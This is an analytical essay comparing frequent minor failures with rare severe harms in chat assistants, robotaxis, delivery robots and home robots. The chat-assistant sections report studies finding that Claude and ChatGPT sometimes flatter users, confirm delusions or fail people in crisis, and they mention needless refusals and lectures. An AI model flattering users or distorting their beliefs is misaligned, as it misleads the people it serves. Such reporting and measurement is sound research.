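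In an OpenAI test, an updated ChatGPT model gave satisfactory answers in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News seems to have misread this result when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 per cent of the time. There is no basis for multiplying 9 per cent by 1.2 million to get 108,000 failures a week.

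Experts don't fully agree on what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They still found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide from a newer model than from GPT-4o.

An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, was less favourable. According to Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the non-profit Common Sense Media used 201 prompts that clinical experts thought called for crisis resources. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 per cent before the launch to 23 per cent after, and the share that offered any medical resource fell from 77 to 74 per cent. Common Sense Media also found that alerts to parents came late or not at all. OpenAI told reporters that the testing did not accurately reflect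 how its safeguards for teenagers work, and that much of it may have taken place before parental controls were fully active (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). The testers wrote the prompts themselves, so the results don't show how often real teenagers receive such replies.

Averages may also hide the conversations that matter most. OpenAI has said that it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its programs for blocking harmful content sometimes underestimate how serious that content is. According to figures it released in October 2026, teenagers average under 15 minutes of use a day, and fewer than 2 per cent chat for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but readers can learn little from it about the few who spend whole evenings talking to a chatbot.

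### Harm between the trivial and the fatal

Most serious trouble in conversations with an assistant doesn't involve a risk of death. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied disempowerment, their term for when a person comes to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

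To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild distortion of reality, and confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them counts as severe. The ratings describe only the potential for disempowerment, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterward.

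Anthropic also published a summary that gives the rates for each level:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild cases per severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 22 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 30 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 130 |

The last column is calculated from the others and is a small test of the idea that frequent, slight failures do more harm. Mild distortions of belief do more total harm than severe ones only if a severe case is less than about 22 times as bad as a mild one. That seems unlikely when the mild case is a wrong statistic and the severe one is a confirmed delusion. The answer is less obvious for actions, where the ratio is about 130. In both cases, mild failures outnumber severe ones by far less than the millions to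 one in the household robot example.

The model's ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues compared them with those of human reviewers and found that more than 95 per cent were within one level. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever the reviewer chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". Sharma and colleagues also say that their figures are not high-precision estimates.

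The study also looked for signs that users had actually been misled or had acted on what Claude told them. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept their false beliefs. Signs of regretted actions appeared in 0.018 per cent, or about 270 conversations. Typically the user had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then wished they hadn't. The consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. A comparison of only curt replies and deaths would omit harms like these, which are much worse than five wasted minutes but much less bad than a death.

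Sharma and colleagues apply such rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and in about 300,000 the user would show severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The rates for adopted beliefs and regretted actions would give 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. These totals assume that another company's chatbot would behave like Claude and attract similar users, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

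Users' ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, as measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. A company that relied on complaints would therefore learn about the unwanted phone number and miss the delusion.

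Ratings also provide the only evidence of a trend. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may have changed over the year. For example, as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have used ratings to complain about them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

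### Minor failures in the records

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer than anything else from either company to giving a rate for minor failures. It measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or praising them too much. The same habit led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what to do in their own lives.

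Another Claude model judged whether the assistant had been frank, stood its ground and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, which is about 1 in 190 of the full 639,000. The rate was 25 per cent when people asked about relationships and 38 per cent when they asked about spirituality. It was 18 per cent when users argued back, compared with 9 per cent when they did not.

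Some of this flattery is more than a minor failure. Telling someone that their short story is brilliant usually does little harm, but agreeing, after hearing one side, that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them might help to end a marriage. The two kinds need very different severity weights, but the rate combines them, so it can't be used as the value of p for either.

Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. In a test that started from real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things also changed between the models. If any of it did, some everyday failures take little effort to reduce, which supports the priority claim.

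Neither company's figures include curt replies, needless refusals or lectures, which may well be the most common minor failures. Both companies were looking for people at risk, and the filter in the disempowerment study discarded conversations unrelated to disempowerment. Software development alone accounts for about 40 per cent of Claude's use, but none of these rates would include an answer that wastes a programmer's afternoon.

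### After the conversation ends

NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. The chatbot had been acting as a therapist named Harry. Her parents and best friend had not known how much she was suffering, and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal. Even such a complete record can't show whether, without a chatbot, she would have confided in one of them or told nobody.

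It is also unclear from OpenAI's totals how often ChatGPT caused or prevented harm. Among 800 million people, some will die by suicide in any week whether or not they use ChatGPT, and a conversation shortly before a death may have hastened it, delayed it or made no difference. Other users may be alive because a reply persuaded them to call someone. OpenAI's figures would count them together with the people ChatGPT failed, because both groups showed signs of suicidal intent. Anthropic found that 22 per cent of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, but it says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Finding out would require following up with users and comparing them with similar people who had not used a chatbot.

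In an invented example, ChatGPT replies badly to 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people each week, and 1 in 10,000 of those bad replies leads to a death that a good reply would have prevented. That makes about 62 avoidable deaths a year, or 2,500 person-years lost if each victim had 40 years left. If a minute of nuisance is as bad as a minute of life lost, minor failures would do as much harm by wasting five minutes of each of the 800 million users' time once every three years. If nuisance is a tenth as bad, equal harm would take about three such failures per user a year.

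If 1 bad reply in 100 led to an avoidable death, there would be about 6,200 such deaths a year. To do as much harm, minor failures would have to waste five minutes of every user's time 33 times a year, or nearly every day if a wasted minute is a tenth as bad as a lost minute of life. Neither company's records show which of the two assumptions is closer to the truth.

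## Public records of robotaxis and delivery robots

Robotaxi failures happen on public streets and may lead to a parking ticket, a police report or a call to the fire department, whereas most of the harm from chat assistants happens after the conversation, where nobody records it. Most of the robotaxi records concern Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States.

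| Event | Place and period | Count | Per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking tickets | San Francisco, 2026 to 19 July | 4,131 | about 120 | no figure |
| Stops of over two minutes in a power cut | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | 1,593 | no mileage for the day | no figure |
| Fire crews or ambulances impeded in the power cut | San Francisco, same day | 3 recorded | no mileage for the day | no figure |
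| Stopped school buses passed illegally | Austin, Texas | 19 recorded | needs a count of buses met | no figure |
| Crashes with any injury | five cities, to June 2026 | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed | five cities, to June 2026 | about 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | five cities, to June 2026 | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

### Parking tickets

San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first 200 days of 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. The fines since January 2025 total nearly $1 million, or about $115 a ticket.

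Electrek (2026) reports that the tickets cluster at certain pick-up and drop-off spots with many pedestrians and little legal kerb space, where the software keeps making the same choice. It describes the count as a byproduct of Waymo's growth, but the number of cars explains only part of the rise. Waymo had about 300 cars in the city in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*, so each got about two tickets that year. In 2026 its 1,200 cars in the whole Bay Area were on course for about six each. The cars may be making more pick-ups, or wardens may be quicker to ticket a car with no driver to move it.

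Mileage is a better denominator for the ticket rate. Waymo reports a total of 67.1 million driverless miles in the Bay Area by the end of March 2026 and 82.4 million by the end of June, a difference of 15.3 million. If the year's tickets were spread evenly, about 1,880 were issued in those three months, or roughly 120 per million miles. The rate inside San Francisco must be higher, because the miles cover the whole Bay Area while the tickets are only from the city.

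A warden also has to be there to issue a ticket. A car that blocks a cycle lane for forty seconds and drives off will rarely get one, so tickets undercount illegal stops by an unknown factor. The city issued about 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, and Waymo received 1 in 2,000 of them. Human drivers stop illegally too, and these figures don't show how many tickets a human taxi driver would get over the same distance.

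The records of moving violations are even sparser. Until July 2026, California police could ticket only human drivers for moving violations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains. San Bruno officers who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn had nobody to ticket. Police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews the notice and can restrict or revoke the company's permit if it doesn't fix the problem. The absence of such tickets before July 2026 therefore doesn't show whether robotaxis obeyed traffic laws.

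### Crashes, and what they cost beside the tickets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance there would have had 841 more crashes with an injury and 55 more with a serious injury or death. Combining these differences with the percentage reductions it reports gives about 183 injury crashes for Waymo against 1,024 for human drivers, and about 3 serious or fatal ones against 58. Three is a small count, but its 95 per cent confidence interval goes up only to about nine, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

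Waymo calculates the human figures from police crash records and mileage in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, its advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent.

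The human average may be a low standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims that used a higher standard, human-driven cars of recent model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars.

These comparisons are incomplete. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes. Its figures cover only surface streets, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Raw crash counts, however, can make Waymo's record look worse than it is. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the rate per million miles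 fell.

Waymo sorts its crashes by type, such as "pedestrian" or "intersection", and these categories don't show whether a car had to choose between victims. But if a Waymo had faced such a choice on these roads and someone had died or been gravely injured, the crash would normally be among the three or so serious ones. Choices with that outcome can therefore have happened at most about once per 90 million miles, and possibly never. This limit doesn't cover crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or those for which the company couldn't get a police report. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company's account, that the car braked hard and hit the child at a lower speed, involves no choice between people.

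Under the assumptions below, the safety gain from Waymo's cars in San Francisco far outweighs the nuisance they cause. Waymo has 0.37 fewer serious crashes per million miles there than human drivers, and gets about 330 parking tickets for each serious crash avoided. If wardens ticket only 1 in 100 illegal stops, and each stop wastes five minutes of other people's time in total, then each avoided crash comes with 33,000 illegal stops and about 115 days of wasted time. A death that takes 40 years of life is more than 100 times as bad as that, even if a wasted minute counts as much as a lost one. The fleet also avoids about 15 crashes with less serious injuries for each serious crash it avoids, and human drivers would have made some of the illegal stops too.

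Nuisances may still be a large part of the harm that Waymo's own cars do. Under the same assumptions, the cars make about 12,000 illegal stops per million miles, which waste about 43 days. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes took 10 years of healthy life from its victims, the loss is about 40 days per million miles. The two harms are roughly equal if a minute of nuisance is as bad as a minute of life lost, but the crashes are nearly ten times worse if it is a tenth as bad. The totals are this close because Waymo's crash rate is low. As a fleet gets safer, nuisance makes up more of the remaining harm, so the claim that minor failures do more harm is more plausible for a very safe robotaxi than for a dangerous one.

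The effect of robotaxis on total crashes also depends heavily on what each ride replaces. At 18 per cent of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose, so its claim that the service would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent before it caused more crashes overall isn't quite right. A ride that replaces a bus journey or a walk may remove no human-driven car from the road, and then even a very safe car adds some risk.

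### A fire crew behind a stopped car

The estimate of five wasted minutes describes an ordinary illegal stop. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut the power in part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. In a filing, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) reconstructed the event from emergency records and three figures that Waymo chose to disclose. The company had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stalled 1,593 times for more than two minutes each. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 stops where somebody had to come and move it.

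At 5.32 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to a working fire near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. The first crew arrived at 5.36. Dispatchers repeated the warning at 5.37, but a Waymo was completely blocking Grant Avenue, and another crew couldn't get past. At 5.43 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services. At 5.53, which was 21 minutes after the first warning, a dispatcher was still on hold.

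The filing doesn't report that anyone was hurt because of the delay, and one crew was already at the fire. On a quiet Saturday, the same car in the same place would have annoyed a few drivers. If it had held up the only crew while somebody was trapped upstairs, that person could have died. The car could have stopped and waited in the same way in all three cases, and the harm would have depended on who was behind it.

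Firefighters at the substation also had to spend time moving a Waymo so that other crews could get in. Elsewhere a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A delay that long would be unpleasant but harmless for many patients and fatal for a few.

The few stops that delay emergency crews can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1,593 stops held up ten people for three minutes. Together those people would have lost about 33 days. A death that takes away 40 years of life is a loss about 440 times as large. So if there was more than a 1 in 440 chance that the three delays to emergency crews would lead to a death, their expected harm was greater than that of all the ordinary hold-ups. If a minute of delay is only a tenth as bad as a minute of lost life, a chance above 1 in 4,400 is enough. A designer who sets the severity weight, s, by looking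 at a typical stop would then miss most of the harm. The weight has to be an average over everything the stop might lead to, including rare outcomes.

Blocking emergency vehicles doesn't cancel out the safety gain. By Waymo's figures, its Bay Area fleet avoided nearly six serious crashes in the spring of 2026 alone. The blockages would have to do harm on that scale to make the fleet more harmful than human drivers.

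But blocked crews are also among the easier harms to prevent. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that California's new rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* reports that companies must also be able to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. Having more people answer the phone would reduce both the traffic jams and the danger, which supports the priority claim without weighing traffic jams against deaths.

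### School buses and freeway works

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Schools in Austin documented 19 times when a Waymo drove past such a bus, and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

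Almost all such incidents end with nobody hurt, so a tally of injuries would leave them out. They still belong with the grave harms and support the risk claim, because the small chance of killing a child is what makes them bad.

Waymo changed its software on 17 November 2025 and said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began to investigate whether the software change had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

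Both sides' claims depend on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, which can't be determined from miles driven. Nineteen violations in 200 encounters would be alarming, but 19 in 200,000 might well be better than human driving. People break this rule too. According to School Bus Fleet, six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus in an Austin case that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating.

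In November 2026, before anyone was injured on a freeway, the California DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state and called its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures. The company points out that the recent construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but a few harmless incidents can't show that the chance of hitting a road worker is low. Waymo's strong safety record on surface streets can't show this either, because those figures exclude freeways.

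### What Waymo has to publish and what it can withhold

Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, including minor ones, and the company publishes files that let others check its crash-rate calculations. Information about the nuisance caused by stopped cars is much harder to get than information about crashes, the harm on which Waymo does best. Waymo tells a state regulator where its cars stop and for how long, but it claims confidentiality for these details, and San Francisco can't see them. The city has asked the regulator to reject such claims.

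Public reports miss many of the stops that driverless cars make. San Francisco identified 42 incidents with driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the Saturday before. Waymo counted 38 times as many stops that day as the city counted incidents. Part of the difference is that many stops were too short for anyone to bother reporting, and some of the city's incidents involved several cars. But the city also says that its staff left problems unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency. Seven of the reports mention blocked buses or trams, including one held up for 41 minutes, and traffic controllers described others that were never recorded. Underreporting may therefore be worst during emergencies, when a blocked street is most dangerous.

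Complaints can also overstate the trouble robotaxis cause, because a driverless car stuck at a junction is a novelty that people film and share, unlike a double-parked delivery van. Unless a city also counts obstructions by conventional vehicles, it can't tell whether robotaxis cause more disruption or are just noticed more.

Waymo also chooses which outcomes its safety page emphasizes. In June 2025 it changed the page to focus on injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments because, according to its release notes, these measure safety directly (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable for judging safety, but readers interested in small harms have to look for minor collisions in the downloadable files. In two in five of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions Waymo reports, no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile per hour.

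If a robotaxi caused a death by delaying an ambulance, neither Waymo's crash comparison nor the patient's death certificate would show it. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, and the certificate would list the patient's illness. Someone would need both the ambulance log and the car's data to connect the car to the death.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

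None of these figures covers delivery robots, which share the pavement with people on foot and in wheelchairs. Their worst outcomes differ from their typical ones at least as much as a car's do, depending on who encounters the robot. Someone walking can step round a stopped robot in a few seconds, but if it has stopped on a kerb ramp, a wheelchair user may have to turn back or go out into the traffic.

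Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's delivery robots make a million trips a year and block a ramp or a narrow stretch of pavement on 10,000 of them. In 9,900 cases, ten walkers lose five seconds each, a total of less than six days. In the other 100, a wheelchair user has to go into the road and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed there. If each would otherwise live another 40 years, the expected loss is 146 days, or about 25 times as much. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the 1 per cent of obstructions that force wheelchair users into the road, so the average pedestrian would truthfully report in a survey that the robots were no trouble.

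A city would need three things to replace these guesses with real rates: the number of trips, the place and length of each stop, and reports from the people who couldn't get past. Operators could supply the trip and stop data from their logs. Complaints are a weak source for the third, because a wheelchair user who keeps finding a ramp blocked may start avoiding the street, so complaints can fall even though the ramp is still blocked.

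## Reports of privacy lapses by robots and devices in the home

No official counts privacy lapses in the home, whereas a warden can ticket a robotaxi that blocks a street. Most of the evidence comes from people who remember a lapse, or from reporters and security researchers who investigate a particular product. Their accounts often describe in detail what went wrong, but they don't show how often it goes wrong, because nobody counts the occasions when similar devices caused no trouble.

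### What people remember

In a 2020 study, Shank and Gott asked people about a moral wrong they had witnessed involving an AI system. Each person chose one of six questions and answered it in their own words. The questions covered different kinds of moral violation, such as those of privacy or purity, and were about either someone who was wronged or an AI system that seemed to act immorally.

The most common complaint, at 31 per cent, was that an AI system had revealed personal information. This information reached colleagues, relatives and the internet because devices shared it with each other, because somebody was near an audio device, or by accident. Another 20 per cent of complaints were about people, often children, being exposed to nudity, pornography, violence or swearing.

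Shank and Gott suggest that people reported these exposures so much because they happen often on personal and home devices. That is plausible, but a share of complaints can't establish how often exposures happen. About 54 million US households had at least one smart home device in 2020, according to a Parks Associates figure cited in Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026). If 1 in 100 of those households had one lapse that year, there were about 540,000 lapses, and if 1 in 10,000 did, there were about 5,400. Exposure could make up 31 per cent of the complaints in either case. The questions may also have raised the share, since asking about privacy reminds people of privacy violations.

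Nobody seems to have repeated the study since chat assistants became popular. Kelley, Cornejo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,011 people in ten countries for *There will be less privacy, of course*, but they asked how people expected AI to affect privacy. The answers are therefore evidence of what people worry about, not of lapses they have seen.

Witnesses also miss many privacy lapses. A family will probably notice if a speaker reads a private message aloud at dinner, but not if a stranger abroad looks at a photograph of their bathroom. The cases below involve strangers, and the people at home would have had little chance of discovering the first two themselves.

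| Case | What others could see | Who could see it | Known scale | Consent | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba test vacuums, 2020 | Photographs inside homes | Contract workers, then social media groups | At least 15 images | To recording, but many testers didn't expect people to look | Handling of the images, and vague terms |
| DJI Romo vacuums, early 2026 | Live video, sound, floor plans | Anyone who extracted the key from one vacuum | About 7,000 vacuums | None | Server security |
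| 1X's NEO robot | Live view of the home | A company employee | No figure | The owner admits the employee each time | Business terms, with no breach reported |
| Tau's cleaning robots, from July 2026 | Video with unblurred faces | The company and its operators | No figure | A condition of the service | Business terms, with no breach reported |

### Photographs from test vacuums

Guo (2022) reported in *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* that gig workers in Venezuela posted pictures of the inside of other people's homes to online forums in autumn 2020. Test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum made by iRobot, had taken the pictures. iRobot had sent them to Scale AI, which hires people to label objects in images so that software can learn to recognise them. One picture showed a woman on the toilet, with her face visible, and another showed a boy of about eight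 or nine.

In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023), Guo said the workers wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes that looked very different from those in Venezuela, and weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy. iRobot had modified the vacuums to collect pictures for training, so the harm came from what people did with the pictures afterwards, not from a malfunction.

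iRobot said that the pictures came from employees and paid testers who had agreed to the collection, and that each test vacuum had a sticker warning of video recording. It said the vacuums it sells automatically delete any image in which they detect a person. It also told the people in the 15 images what had happened and ended its contract with Scale AI.

Nearly a dozen testers then came forward to dispute what they had agreed to, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The main agreement was about 1,300 words long and allowed iRobot to use images for "machine learning and object detection", but it didn't mention that people would look at them. An iRobot spokesman replied that tests involving labelling had their own terms. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, thought the company had disclosed the collection responsibly,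 but he still objected that a contractor had been able to export the images, a problem that a clearer consent form would not have fixed.

Fifteen leaked images reached reporters, but there were probably more. After interviewing labellers and researchers, MIT Technology Review thought it unlikely that these were the only ones to end up online. Even with an accurate total, the share of images that leaked could be calculated only if iRobot also published how many it had sent out for labelling.

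### One key for 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller and found that he had access to thousands of other people's vacuums. According to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's first report, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted his own vacuum's token, a digital key that gives an owner access to his device's data.

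The vacuums send their messages through a central server, which sorts them into channels called topics. Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that a customer's key should open only the topics for that customer's device. DJI had not set this limit, so any valid key opened every customer's topics. Encryption didn't help, because it protects messages from outsiders and Azdoufal's program had logged in as a customer.

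In a demonstration for The Verge, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, which included details of the rooms the vacuums were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. One of the reporter's colleagues was reviewing a vacuum, and Azdoufal used its serial number to obtain an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. He said he could also watch and listen through the vacuums and had tested this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to the camera and microphone on the colleague's vacuum.

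Although 7,000 families were exposed, DJI told The Verge that unauthorised access to live video was extremely rare. It linked nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, says the company found no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data.

The published accounts report no independent confirmation of these findings, and DJI had already been wrong about the flaw once. About half an hour after the company told The Verge that it had resolved the problem, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him messages. DJI later explained that its first update, on 8 February, had not reached every server, and that a second on 10 February completed the repair. Its assurance about video also does not cover the floor plans and cleaning records,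 some of which did reach a stranger's laptop.

In 2024, hackers with similar access took over Ecovacs robot vacuums, chased people's pets with them and shouted racist slurs through their speakers. The Romo flaw could have had much worse results if hackers like these had found it before Azdoufal reported it.

The AI Incident Database's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) records the event as a single incident. That is reasonable for a catalogue of events, but anyone who used it to count affected homes would undercount them by a factor of thousands. The database also lists AI as the main cause, which is doubtful. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* attributes the lapse to flaws in DJI's security checks, and a connected doorbell with no AI could have had the same fault.

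### Robots with a person behind the camera

NEO, a humanoid household robot from the company 1X, lets a stranger see into the home by design. NEO is supposed to do simple chores by itself. For a task it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who puts on a virtual reality headset and controls the robot while looking through its cameras.

The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes several safeguards. The employee can't connect until the owner gives permission by voice or by phone, and lights around the robot's ears change colour during the session. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that NEO may not enter. Owners can also refuse to let the company use their data to improve the robot.

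These measures still leave a lot in view. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it. An owner can also control NEO remotely and see through its cameras, so the person watching the family may be a relative instead of an employee.

The safeguards also work only if 1X's security does. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* calls it very unlikely that an intruder would suddenly use NEO to roam someone's home. The Romo case is a reason to be less confident, because Azdoufal could watch his own vacuum's live video without entering its security PIN. The case doesn't show that NEO has a similar flaw, but it does show that a promised control may fail to restrict access, and owners usually can't test it.

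Tau Robotics, which began sending cleaning robots into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, gives customers less choice because it doesn't let them opt out of recording. A visit costs $30 an hour, and a human operator controls the robot remotely. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes the company's website as saying that the video "is not a byproduct of the cleaning. It is the training data". Tau makes no separate copy with faces blurred, though it says it has disabled the robots' microphones. It is at least open about training its models on unblurred faces, whereas iRobot's main agreement didn't tell testers that people would see their pictures.

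The Gadgeteer (2026) regards the footage as what Tau really gets in return for the service. But the $30 fee doesn't measure how much customers value their privacy. Tau may be running the service at a loss to attract customers, and the people who care most about privacy will not book a visit at any price.

### Small lapses and large breaches

If a thousand speakers each reveal one surprise birthday present, those are a thousand minor failures in separate homes, and most of the people affected will laugh about them. An expected-harm calculation can add up these small harms if it makes sense to add harms to different people. The Romo flaw was one event with one cause. It may have caused most owners only some worry, but it could have been devastating for a few.

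Suppose, with invented numbers, that smart speakers in 7,000 homes each reveal one embarrassing fact in a year. Suppose also that a flaw lets outsiders access the cameras in another 7,000 homes. There is a 1 in 20 chance that a criminal finds the flaw before a researcher does, in which case the criminal publishes one intimate recording from each of 100 homes. The expected number of published recordings is five, so the flaw does more expected harm than the speakers if one published recording is more than 1,400 times as bad as one embarrassing disclosure. If the criminal's chance is only 1 in 200, a recording has to be more than 14,000 times as bad.

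Both problems affect 7,000 homes, so the number of homes is little help in judging which is worse. Someone who argues that frequent minor failures do more harm can't count every exposed home as a minor failure and then base the severity weight on the worst recording they can imagine.

A criminal may also gain more from access to all the homes together than from access to each one separately. With thousands of floor plans, approximate locations and camera feeds, a burglar could look for homes that are empty and worth robbing. In that case the harm per exposed home grows with the number of homes exposed, which is one reason to treat correlated failures separately from scattered lapses.

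None of the four cases shows a robot misjudging what it may tell to whom, which is what laboratory tests of privacy judgement try to measure. iRobot's contractors shared pictures, DJI failed to restrict its server, and 1X and Tau put a human operator behind the camera by design, so better judgement by the robots would have done little to prevent these cases. The reports Shank and Gott collected come closer to describing an indiscreet machine, but they don't show how often machines are indiscreet.

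Some remedies are fairly easy, though. DJI fixed the Romo flaw with two updates to its own servers, and owners didn't have to do anything. According to Engadget, another vacuum maker, Matic, states in its privacy policy that its robots process data on the device and send maps to the owner's phone over the home Wi-Fi. Data that stays at home can't leak from a company's server. A few weeks spent on access checks or local processing could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, which supports the priority claim but not the nuisance claim, because much of the prevented harm would come from rare, serious breaches.

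### Guests and children

A customer who understands Tau's terms and books a cleaning anyway has agreed to the recording in exchange for a clean flat, even if she dislikes the terms. If the company does only what it said it would, the visit should not count as a privacy lapse for that customer.

A household robot can record people who haven't agreed to it, such as the customer's flatmate, a child who walks through the room, or a friend whose face appears in a photograph on the wall. Tau requires an adult to stay at home throughout the robot's visit, as PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports, but this doesn't ensure that everyone in the footage has consented. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, proposes that anyone who shares a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy, which is hard to achieve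 in a home where one person signs the contract.

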